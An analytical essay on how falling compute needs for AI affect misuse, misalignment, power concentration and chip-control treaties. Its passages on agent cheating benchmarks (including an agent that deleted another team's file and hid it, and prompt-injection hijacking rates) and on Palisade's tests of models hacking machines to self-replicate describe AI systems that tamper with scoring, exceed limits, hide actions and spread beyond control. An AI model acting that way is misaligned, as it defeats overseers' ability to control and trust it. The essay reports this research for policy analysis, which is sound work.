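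Lawfare urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The open-weight models of 2026 are too large to run on a desktop and not yet that capable. Small models had been matching frontier models' scores on tests of general ability 6 to 12 months later. At that pace, a desktop model would match Mythos Preview in general ability between October 2026 and April 2027. Matching it in hacking would probably take longer, because open-weight models are far behind on long attacks.

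GLM-5.2 is therefore good evidence that capable models are cheap to run, at least for anyone who can rent a few data-centre chips. It also supports fast following, in which well-funded companies match the leaders within months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported an outside firm's suggestion that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. If so, GLM-5.2's quality depended partly on American companies' spending.

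The tests measure what a model can do, not how much compute went into it, so they are not evidence that original training now takes little compute. Nor do they suggest that little compute is enough to reach the frontier, since the best American models still led on every test of complete attacks. However, GLM-5.3's CyberGym score suggests that Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, was too sweeping when he told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model.

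The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 comes closest to showing that hacking skills can be reproduced cheaply. It took Z.ai two months, and according to the model card, the company kept the same base model and made all of the gains in post-training. Axios reported that this included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team could in principle have trained it in a similar way without repeating the expensive first stage. That team would still have needed realistic practice environments, people who knew how to build them, and enough compute to run the training. If a small team can obtain all of these, limits on large training runs won't stop people from adding hacking skills to models that are already public.

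## How cheap capability changes the mix of risks

Hacking is one form of misuse. AI could also do harm through misalignment or by giving a few people too much power. Lower computing requirements affect these three risks differently.

| Risk | Cheap running | Cheap reproduction | Cheap frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Rises, because users need no provider who could stop them | Rises further, because keeping weights secret only buys time | Rises most, because defenders get little warning |
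| Misalignment | Changes form: few designs, but many copies that nobody can recall | Rises somewhat: more developers, mostly building systems that others have already studied | Rises most: many developers build systems that nobody has tested |
| Concentrated power | Falls somewhat, but owners of many chips keep an advantage | Falls for older capabilities, while the leaders keep the newest | Changes form: chips matter more than methods, and a secret discovery could briefly put a small group far ahead |

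### Fraud and disinformation on ordinary computers

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND collected test scores for over 5,000 downloadable language models and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average on six benchmarks. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The data seem to end around May 2025, when the best model included averaged 52%, so they describe an earlier generation of models.

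Puri then estimated how much computing power four harmful campaigns would need, using real cases to set their scale. In one case, from 2015, criminals posing as employees of the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti tricked staff into wiring them over $46 million. In another, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 divisive tweets about Brexit. The other two campaigns involved mass-producing fake nude images for blackmail and making phone calls in a cloned voice.

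Puri measured the computation that small text, image and speech models use per item, then ran simulations with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes. To allow for extra work, such as researching victims online, Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten. Even so, a large part of each campaign's range fell within the capacity of one Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the upper estimate for every campaign.

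A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so low. Ubiquiti had about 1,000 employees, and Puri assumes about ten emails to each. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes 300 tokens per email, the campaign takes 3 million tokens. Generating them takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token. A computer that wrote the emails one at a time, at 100 tokens a second, would finish in a little over eight hours.

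Governments can't solve this problem by lowering the limits on hardware, because ordinary users often need more computing than the criminals do. Puri estimates that predicting the shapes of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and that training a system to recommend advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. A limit low enough to prevent the email fraud would therefore also prevent a biology laboratory from making these protein predictions.

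The figures don't support Puri's further conclusion that all five of the ordinary workloads studied use more computation than all of the campaigns. A day of transcription in a 20-seat call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, and a day of screening email for a company of 1,000 people takes 10^14 to 10^15, both less than the rough figure for the fraud. The practical conclusion still holds, because companies do this work every day, and a year of email screening would use about as much computation as the fraud or more.

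The study provides less evidence about how much damage cheap models would do, because it counts only the cost of producing content. Its fraud simulation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's email accounts, and leaves out the work of moving stolen money. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, though one experiment cited in the study found that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. The criminals who defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015 did so without a modern language model. Cheap AI mainly saves such criminals labour, so it helps them most when they are short of it.

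When models are cheap to run, the misuser also escapes supervision by companies such as OpenAI, which has closed accounts that people were using for cyberattacks. The misuser is still limited to what the best published or stolen model can do, and in 2026 hacking tests, open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the closed frontier. If models are also cheap to reproduce, nobody needs to publish or steal the weights, and a group can train a model for a particular crime. The leading developers can still warn others about what is coming, since cheaper training improves their own systems too. If frontier capabilities themselves become cheap to develop, an attacker could be the first to have a new one, and defenders might learn about it from the attack.

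### Working through one capability

The effect on misuse depends on how many people can do something, how many of them want to, how often they succeed and how much damage they do:

expected harm = able actors × chance each tries × chance of success × damage.

The table applies this to one year of frauds like the one against Ubiquiti. The damage figure is Ubiquiti's actual loss, which is far above the typical loss in such a fraud. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

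| | Able actors | Chance each tries | Chance of success | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups only | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | $46 million | $92 million |
| Cheap running | 20,000 | 5% | 2% | $46 million | $920 million |
| Cheap reproduction | 30,000 | 5% | 2% | $46 million | $1.38 billion |
| Cheap frontier | 30,000 | 5% | 4% | $46 million | $2.76 billion |

In the second row, small models do the writing, so many more people can run the fraud. The newcomers are less committed to crime, which lowers the average chance that a person tries it. The third row adds people who could not get suitable weights but can now train their own model. In the last row, the attackers' systems are as good as those that filter the victims' email, so the chance of success doubles.

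The result depends heavily on what the newcomers want, so evidence that many more people could commit a crime is only weak evidence that many more will. When models are cheap to run, the 1,000 skilled groups make 100 attempts and the 19,000 newcomers make 900. If the newcomers tried only a tenth as often, there would be 190 attempts and expected harm would be about $175 million, less than double the original figure.

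The formula also shows why some defences work regardless of who has AI. Suppose companies required staff to confirm every large transfer by calling a known number, and this cut the chance of success to a tenth. Expected harm when models take little compute to run would fall back to $92 million. Keeping weights secret reduces only the number of able actors, and stops working once others can train an equivalent model.

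An average is less informative for a deadly pathogen. Companies can learn from one fraud before the next, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone adapted, so the chance of at least one successful attack matters most. That chance might stay low even if expert advice became free, because an attacker would still need access to a laboratory, as Puri points out. Better protection of laboratories and materials could therefore matter more as AI gets cheaper.

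### Why the least careful developer matters most

The risk of misalignment depends heavily on how careful developers are. The earlier calculation with five and 500 developers used the same 1% chance of losing control of a system for each developer, but in practice some are more careful than others. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% chance of losing control and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one loses control is 20.3%, nearly all of it due to the fifth.

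If the four careful developers share a secret method that removes 99% of their own risk, the total risk is still 20.0%. If they instead publish a weaker method that halves the risk, and all five developers use it, the total falls to 10.2%. When one failure would be enough for a catastrophe, a safety method does little good unless the least careful developer uses it.

A small developer will use a safety method only if it is public, cheap and easy. It can't copy what a rival keeps secret, and it probably won't double its training budget or hire fifty specialists for safety. Having such methods matters more as the number of developers grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one. They don't help with people who want a dangerous system, since those people can leave them out.

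Some evidence indicates how much current systems differ. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the rate of cheating by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

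| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models come from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. According to the report, open-weight models were much easier to hijack with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. These attacks worked 64.7% of the time on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% of the time on the most resistant Gemini model.

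The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, even though all of these models come from organisations with far more money than a typical newcomer. The two that cheated most are closed models from large companies, so neither wealth nor secrecy guarantees good behaviour. Google's models also differ widely from one another. Hundreds of small developers would probably produce at least as wide a range.

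The exact order is less reliable. The margins of error are wide, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that in the institute's hacking tests, older OpenAI models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and older Anthropic models in 7.8% to 9.1%. Gray Swan's results put the two companies in the opposite order.

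Cheating on a storage task is also far less serious than escaping human control. But in research published in August, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The cheating rates are at least evidence that some developers are better than others at getting models to respect limits.

If powerful models take little computing power to run but a lot to train, only a few organisations train them, so the care those organisations take still matters a great deal. Their mistakes are harder to correct, because a developer can't recall a flawed model from everyone who has downloaded it. If reproducing existing capabilities takes little computing power, more developers will build models, but most of their systems will resemble ones that already exist. These developers can learn from earlier failures if the leading developers report them.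 If advancing the frontier takes little computing power, an inexperienced team could build a system more capable than any that researchers have studied, and might not recognise the danger.

### Systems that copy themselves

If a misaligned system needs a large data centre, its operator can stop it by cutting the power. A system that runs on modest hardware could spread to many places, and people would have to find and disable every copy. METR (2024) calls the general danger "rogue replication" and warns that copies running on hidden clusters would be hard to shut down. Its researchers disagree about whether weak agents could reach a dangerous scale.

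Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In a longer demonstration, the same model started in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

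The researchers deliberately made the task easy. Each target machine had one simple flaw and no further defences, and suitable chips were available. The models were also following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would try to spread on their own. But performance improved rapidly between models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, set up a working copy of an open-weight model in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%.

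Whether a self-copying AI system keeps spreading depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If each makes five attempts and a third succeed, each copy produces 1.67 new ones on average, and the tenth generation will have about 165 copies for every original. If only 1% of attempts succeed, each copy produces 0.05 new ones on average and the spread soon dies out. Ordinary computer security could therefore be enough to stop the spread, although a system that learned from its attempts might succeed more often.

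When a model needs less computing power to run, more computers could host a copy. AISI divides replication in the wild into tasks that include obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines and acquiring money or computing power. For an open-weight model, the first task is already done because the weights are public. In the Palisade experiments, some agents found the public weights and downloaded them from the internet. As models shrink, they can run on gaming computers, which are far more common than data-centre chips.

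A hypothetical system that controlled 100,000 gaming computers, each sustaining 10^14 operations per second, would have about as much processing power as 34,000 H100s. That is 2% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. Slow home internet connections would make it hard to train a large new model across these machines, but each could run a separate copy of the system. The copies could steal money, rent more computing power or look for more machines to infect.

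Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Watkins worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) also argues that current models are so large that covert spread would be easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Both reasons for reassurance assume that capable models take a lot of resources to run, so neither would hold if such models needed little computing power.

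### Whether cheap AI disperses power

Many people hope that lower computing requirements for AI will prevent a few companies or governments from becoming too powerful. If a newspaper, an opposition party or a small country can run a capable system on its own hardware, nobody can cut off its access. Encryption is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Governments kept much of it to themselves until ordinary computers became fast enough to run it, and it now protects almost everyone who uses the internet. However, encryption mostly protects its users, while AI can help people attack as well as defend.

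Even if a model needs little computing power, whoever owns more chips can run more copies of it. A model like GLM-5.2 takes about five H100s per copy, so OpenAI's estimated capacity of 1.7 million H100s could hold 340,000 copies if it were used for nothing else. A company with 50 H100s could hold ten. If better methods cut the hardware needed to a tenth, OpenAI could hold 3.4 million copies and the smaller company 100, which is still a ratio of 34,000 to one.

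How much this ratio matters depends on the task. Ten copies may be enough to write a legal complaint or check a government's budget, and 340,000 would do no better. In a contest, such as the race to find software flaws, the larger number could be decisive. AI that needs little computing power therefore helps weaker groups look after themselves much more than it helps them compete directly with stronger ones.

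The amount of surveillance AI can do also grows with the number of copies running, and Puri accepts that limits on compute would help restrain it, but those limits would have to be strict. Suppose a government wants a 30-billion-parameter model to read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people. That takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day, which about 1,200 H100s could supply. Most governments can afford that many chips, though a hobbyist can't. If the same work took a tenth of the compute, 120 chips would be enough. Falling costs could strengthen a repressive government at home while reducing its dependence on foreign AI companies.

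A small group could also use AI to seize power. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and coups often fail when enough of these people refuse. If AI systems can do much of that work, a small group needs fewer willing helpers. Its chances are best if nobody else has comparable systems. That exclusive control is harder to keep when others can reproduce the systems with little computing power, because courts, legislators and rival agencies can soon have their own systems to detect and resist a plot.

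Low computing requirements offer less protection if they apply only to running models and not to training them, because everyone may then depend on the same few downloadable models. Someone who tampered with the training data for one of these models could give every copy a hidden loyalty. Organisations that trained their own models independently would be harder to compromise all at once.

If dangerous capabilities required little computing power, they could at first be concentrated in one small group. If Byrnes is right, such a group could discover a much better learning method without regulators noticing and have by far the most capable AI in the world for some months. Once the method leaked, others would catch up, and owning the most chips would again be the main advantage.

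Wide dispersal has dangers of its own. Three states with powerful offensive AI form three pairs that could come into conflict, while thirty form 435. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each state would have more rivals to watch and less certainty about what they could do. A government that feared a sudden attack might strike first. Deterrence also works poorly against a small group that nobody can identify and that may have no territory or population to protect.

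The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their hostility, because both feared a world in which many states had them. The United States and China might cooperate for the same reason on AI that can design cheap weapons. Nuclear material is scarce and hard to produce, however, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of facilities. If dangerous AI needed little computing power, two governments enforcing a similar agreement would have to monitor researchers and privately owned computers around the world. That would require enormous surveillance powers, which the governments could abuse. Requiring many officials to approve any use of the most powerful systems, as some states do with nuclear weapons, would make abuse harder, but only if those officials were free to refuse.

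## What remains of chip controls and treaty verification

An agreement to inspect only large data centres would need much less surveillance than one that also covered researchers and private computers. Whether it could work depends on how much hardware a violation takes. Peter Barnett examines this in *The Closing Window*, which asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they one day wanted to. Nobody has run such a system, so researchers can only describe one and work out what would make it fail. Several of them, including Barnett, work at MIRI, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. They therefore have a reason to present controls as workable, so the weaknesses they admit deserve particular attention.

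### A regime built on counting chips

Barnett's regime follows a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban large training runs, move big groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. The draft sets these limits:

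| What the draft covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ban on training new models | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Chip clusters that owners must register | Above the speed or memory of 16 H100s |

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, the chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models freely, but would need years to train one large enough to break the ban.

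The ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues wanted a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and because better methods will make runs of that size produce more capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the ban at 10^25 FLOP, and two other proposals would set it at 10^27. A higher limit is less burdensome and easier to enforce, since violators need more chips, but it leaves a smaller safety margin as algorithms improve.

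People could keep running existing models. Inspectors would have to verify that registered chips were not training forbidden new models, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

### Hidden chips are the first weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute needs fall, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

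| Size of facility | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't solve the problem of finding small data centres either. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers are large enough that they could hide a 0.1-megawatt load.

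The draft's limit of 16 H100s is less than 1/600 of what satellites can reliably detect. To find anything in between, governments would depend on sales records, informants and inspections. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest. But that might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and about 70,000 H100s would have been enough to train Grok 4 in nine months.

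Koopmanschap and Barten don't think others could rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government hid its chips. But their estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them or their main components. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, however low the limit on training compute was. In the worst case, governments could halt production. This advantage will shrink if China or others build independent supply chains. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards.

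### Lowering the limits as methods improve

Suppose training a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls 3× a year, the rate the draft assumes without limits on research, training it will take less compute than the banned amount after about four years. After a little over eight years, 16 H100s could train it in a week. If the compute required falls 10× a year, these points would come after two and four years.

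If dangerous capabilities came to require less computing power, the limits in the draft could be lowered unusually quickly for a treaty. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But lowering the threshold for banned training alone would achieve little, because even if it fell to 10^23 FLOP, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in ten weeks.

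The registration limit would therefore have to fall as fast as compute needs do. If needs fell 3× a year, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than the computing power of one gaming card after four. If they fell 10× a year, it would reach that level in two years. Scher and colleagues think a limit of eight might become necessary, but they chose 16 partly because lower limits are less and less feasible to enforce. A limit of five would also start to cover ordinary research workstations, which often have four to eight chips.

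### Training spread across many sites

Better methods also allow developers to train one model in several places. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and exchange less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Both make a project harder to find, and decentralised training also makes it harder to stop, because a government has no single operator to order to shut it down.

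Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft's ban without owning any cluster powerful enough to need registration. That estimate extrapolates far beyond existing experiments. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the banned amount. Spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the total number of chips it needs, and usually increases it, so tracking chips remains useful.

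MIRI responded by changing the draft, which had originally based registration only on a cluster's speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A site with less memory has to train a smaller model or share the work with other sites, and both are inefficient. MIRI expected this to nearly double the cost of a secret project, but Rahman later put the increase at about 50%, which a government could easily pay. More usefully, the project would need about five times as many sites, and therefore more staff who might report it. The burden on others is low, because typical workstations and single servers have memory well below the limit.

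Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose employees are harder for foreign authorities to reach. Registering chips and verifying their location would work better against states, though many existing chips lack the necessary features. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, since most of it is encrypted and the volume may not look unusual. Slowing everyone's internet connection would hinder private groups, but Rahman rejects it because it would place an extreme burden on the public.

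Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips inside registered data centres, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this works less well if training comes to consist mostly of running the model, with only occasional updates. Training by trial and error already works partly this way.

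### Why governments can't verify that a model is gone

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind. Collecting chips that have spread around the world would be difficult, but perhaps possible. Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse:

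- continued algorithmic progress;
- new kinds of AI that need much less training compute, or models that become dangerous when they run for longer;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do great harm directly, models that could substantially help to build harmful ones, and models that someone could modify to do either.

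Training such a model is hard to reverse even if the developer keeps it secret, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, since developers spread the model across groups of chips and regularly save its progress. Inspectors can watch a developer delete a file, but they can't tell whether another copy exists. If one does, the deletion achieves nothing, unlike the destruction of a nuclear warhead, which leaves one fewer in the world. Even a complete log of the training run might not be enough to rule out other copies, because the owner of the chips could try to extract the weights through physical measurements.

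### Monitoring the use of models

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. They could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Many AI companies already screen their customers' requests for such misuse, so a government could start with those companies. But GLM-5.2 fits on five H100s, so a cluster just small enough to escape registration could hold three copies.

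To prevent this, the registration limit would have to be below five H100s, and lower still as models shrink. Inspectors would also learn more about what people use AI for, unless somebody develops reliable ways to check a model without seeing its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in the policy literature no comprehensive framework for governing inference. Monitoring could probably limit mass use in large data centres, but it could not stop small groups from using a model whose weights are public.

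The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem by assuming that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That view is harder to defend now that METR has attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. An agreement signed now might need to monitor inference from the start, at least in the largest data centres.

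If compute needs kept falling, controlling AI through hardware would eventually require governments to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say that it would be morally undesirable. A state would need access to machines in millions of homes, and most of the owners would be doing nothing wrong. A government that respects privacy would have to give up hardware controls before this point.

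### What chip controls can still achieve

Even if reproducing a dangerous capability comes to require little compute, chip controls can still delay a rival. A country with a tenth of the compute needed for some capability has to wait for the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes about two years if it falls 3× a year and one year if it falls 10× a year. The wait may be shorter because the country can also download or distil other people's models. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in many tests despite US export controls, though nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by encouraging the rival to develop its own chips, while lax ones allow continual evasion.

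As long as the most capable models need huge clusters, governments can also use controls to identify which developers to question before a new capability spreads. Chips still limit how many copies of a model an actor can run. Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone the means to use it at scale. A group with five H100s might plan one attack with GLM-5.2, but it couldn't run thousands of copies against thousands of targets at once. This limit matters much less for someone making a pathogen, who may need only one good answer from the model.

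If frontier AI required little computing power, chip controls would limit only the number of copies that could be run. Even that limit might fail against a misaligned system that could break into other computers to get more hardware.

### Whether to act before controls weaken

Barnett and the draft both conclude that governments should act early. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first too dangerous to exist. If a government waits for clear evidence, that evidence may come from a model whose deletion nobody can verify. Meanwhile, companies continue to sell chips around the world, and states that see the military value of AI have more reason to build secret facilities.

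The technology for verification also takes years to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that devices to measure computation on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If compute needs fell 3× a year, they would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues expect development to take another two to five years, but they hope that engineers could then add such features to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could use simpler measures in the meantime. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around them, unless AI was rapidly accelerating research.

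The main objection to early restrictions is that they would certainly do harm but might not help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up valuable uses of AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. The resulting delay would be of unknown length, and it would help only if people used it to make AI safer or to prepare for it.

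The length of the delay is especially hard to predict. In the earlier example, the compute needed for a capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to the 10^24 limit in two years at 10× a year, but in ten years at the 1.57× rate from Patel and Han's experiments. The slower rate gives governments time to wait for better evidence, but at the faster rate the ban might become much less effective before inspectors had finished setting it up, unless limits on research slowed progress. Governments have reason to decide soon whether to use a control that will stop working, but that doesn't mean its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

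Barnett avoids part of this objection by recommending preparations instead of an immediate halt. Governments would find out who owns existing chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy hardware. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections and make developers report dangerous capabilities.

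These steps are much easier to justify than a ban, because most of them would also help to enforce export controls or give warning of new threats. They would still meet political opposition. Many countries would object to chips that stop working unless they report their location, because this gives foreign authorities some power over the chips' owners. But a chip register is one of the cheaper measures, and each year of unrecorded sales will make it harder to compile.

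## Controls on research, data and model outputs

If dangerous AI needs fewer chips, the scarce inputs may be the knowledge of how to train a good model, the data to train it on, and access to a stronger model whose answers a less advanced developer can copy. A chip register does not stop a better training method from spreading, and such a method may fit in a few lines of code. Companies and governments have tried to control all three inputs, with mixed results.

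### Secrecy inside companies

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The analysis by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much this slows others down. It implies that the companies' own methods cut the compute needed for a modest test score nearly sevenfold. A follower whose methods improved 10× a year would need about ten months to close that gap, and one improving 3× a year would need 21 months.

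Secrecy delays others only until the secret gets out. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions may deter future theft, but they can't remove knowledge that people already have.

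Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, which left outsiders less able to judge how long compute controls will last.

### The research ban in the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research. Scher and colleagues argue that without the ban, better algorithms would undo the treaty's limits on compute. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady yearly gains. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate of 3× a year. Another such jump might come with little warning.

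The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper in compute;
- methods for training across many sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. A technical body would decide which restricted work could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. Member states would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The draft allows the restrictions to be extended to other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones, so it could in principle cover the research that worries Byrnes.

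The number of people affected depends heavily on how broad the technical body makes the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could plausibly keep track of the top companies' technical staff, but hardly of everyone with basic technical knowledge.

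American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each country would set its own penalties for violations. Scher and colleagues also think rewards could help. In 1994 governments set up a centre that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check compliance. Scher trusts intelligence agencies and whistleblowers most to find secret projects. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Software could read all the research code in organisations that have declared themselves and report only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors could also check training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret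 group could still make a discovery but couldn't easily use it in the largest data centres.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1.26× a year instead of 10×. The wait before one consumer chip could start to reproduce a 10^26 FLOP system would then grow from 4.5 years to 45. Progress would slow less if many researchers currently duplicate one another's work. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, compute needs would fall about 2× a year and the wait would be 14 years. Either delay is much longer than company secrecy could provide, but both estimates depend on a figure that Scher calls speculative.

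Small projects are the main difficulty. Eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the innovations Barnett listed, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research programmes.

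AI systems that can do research would make a ban much harder to enforce. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model's weights, but no human experts who might talk or whose absence a government might notice. One advantage, according to Scher, is that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of human researchers.

### China's draft technology controls

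On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse of systems that write and alter malicious software. Exporters had to start registering some transfers that day, and the public could comment until 15 November.

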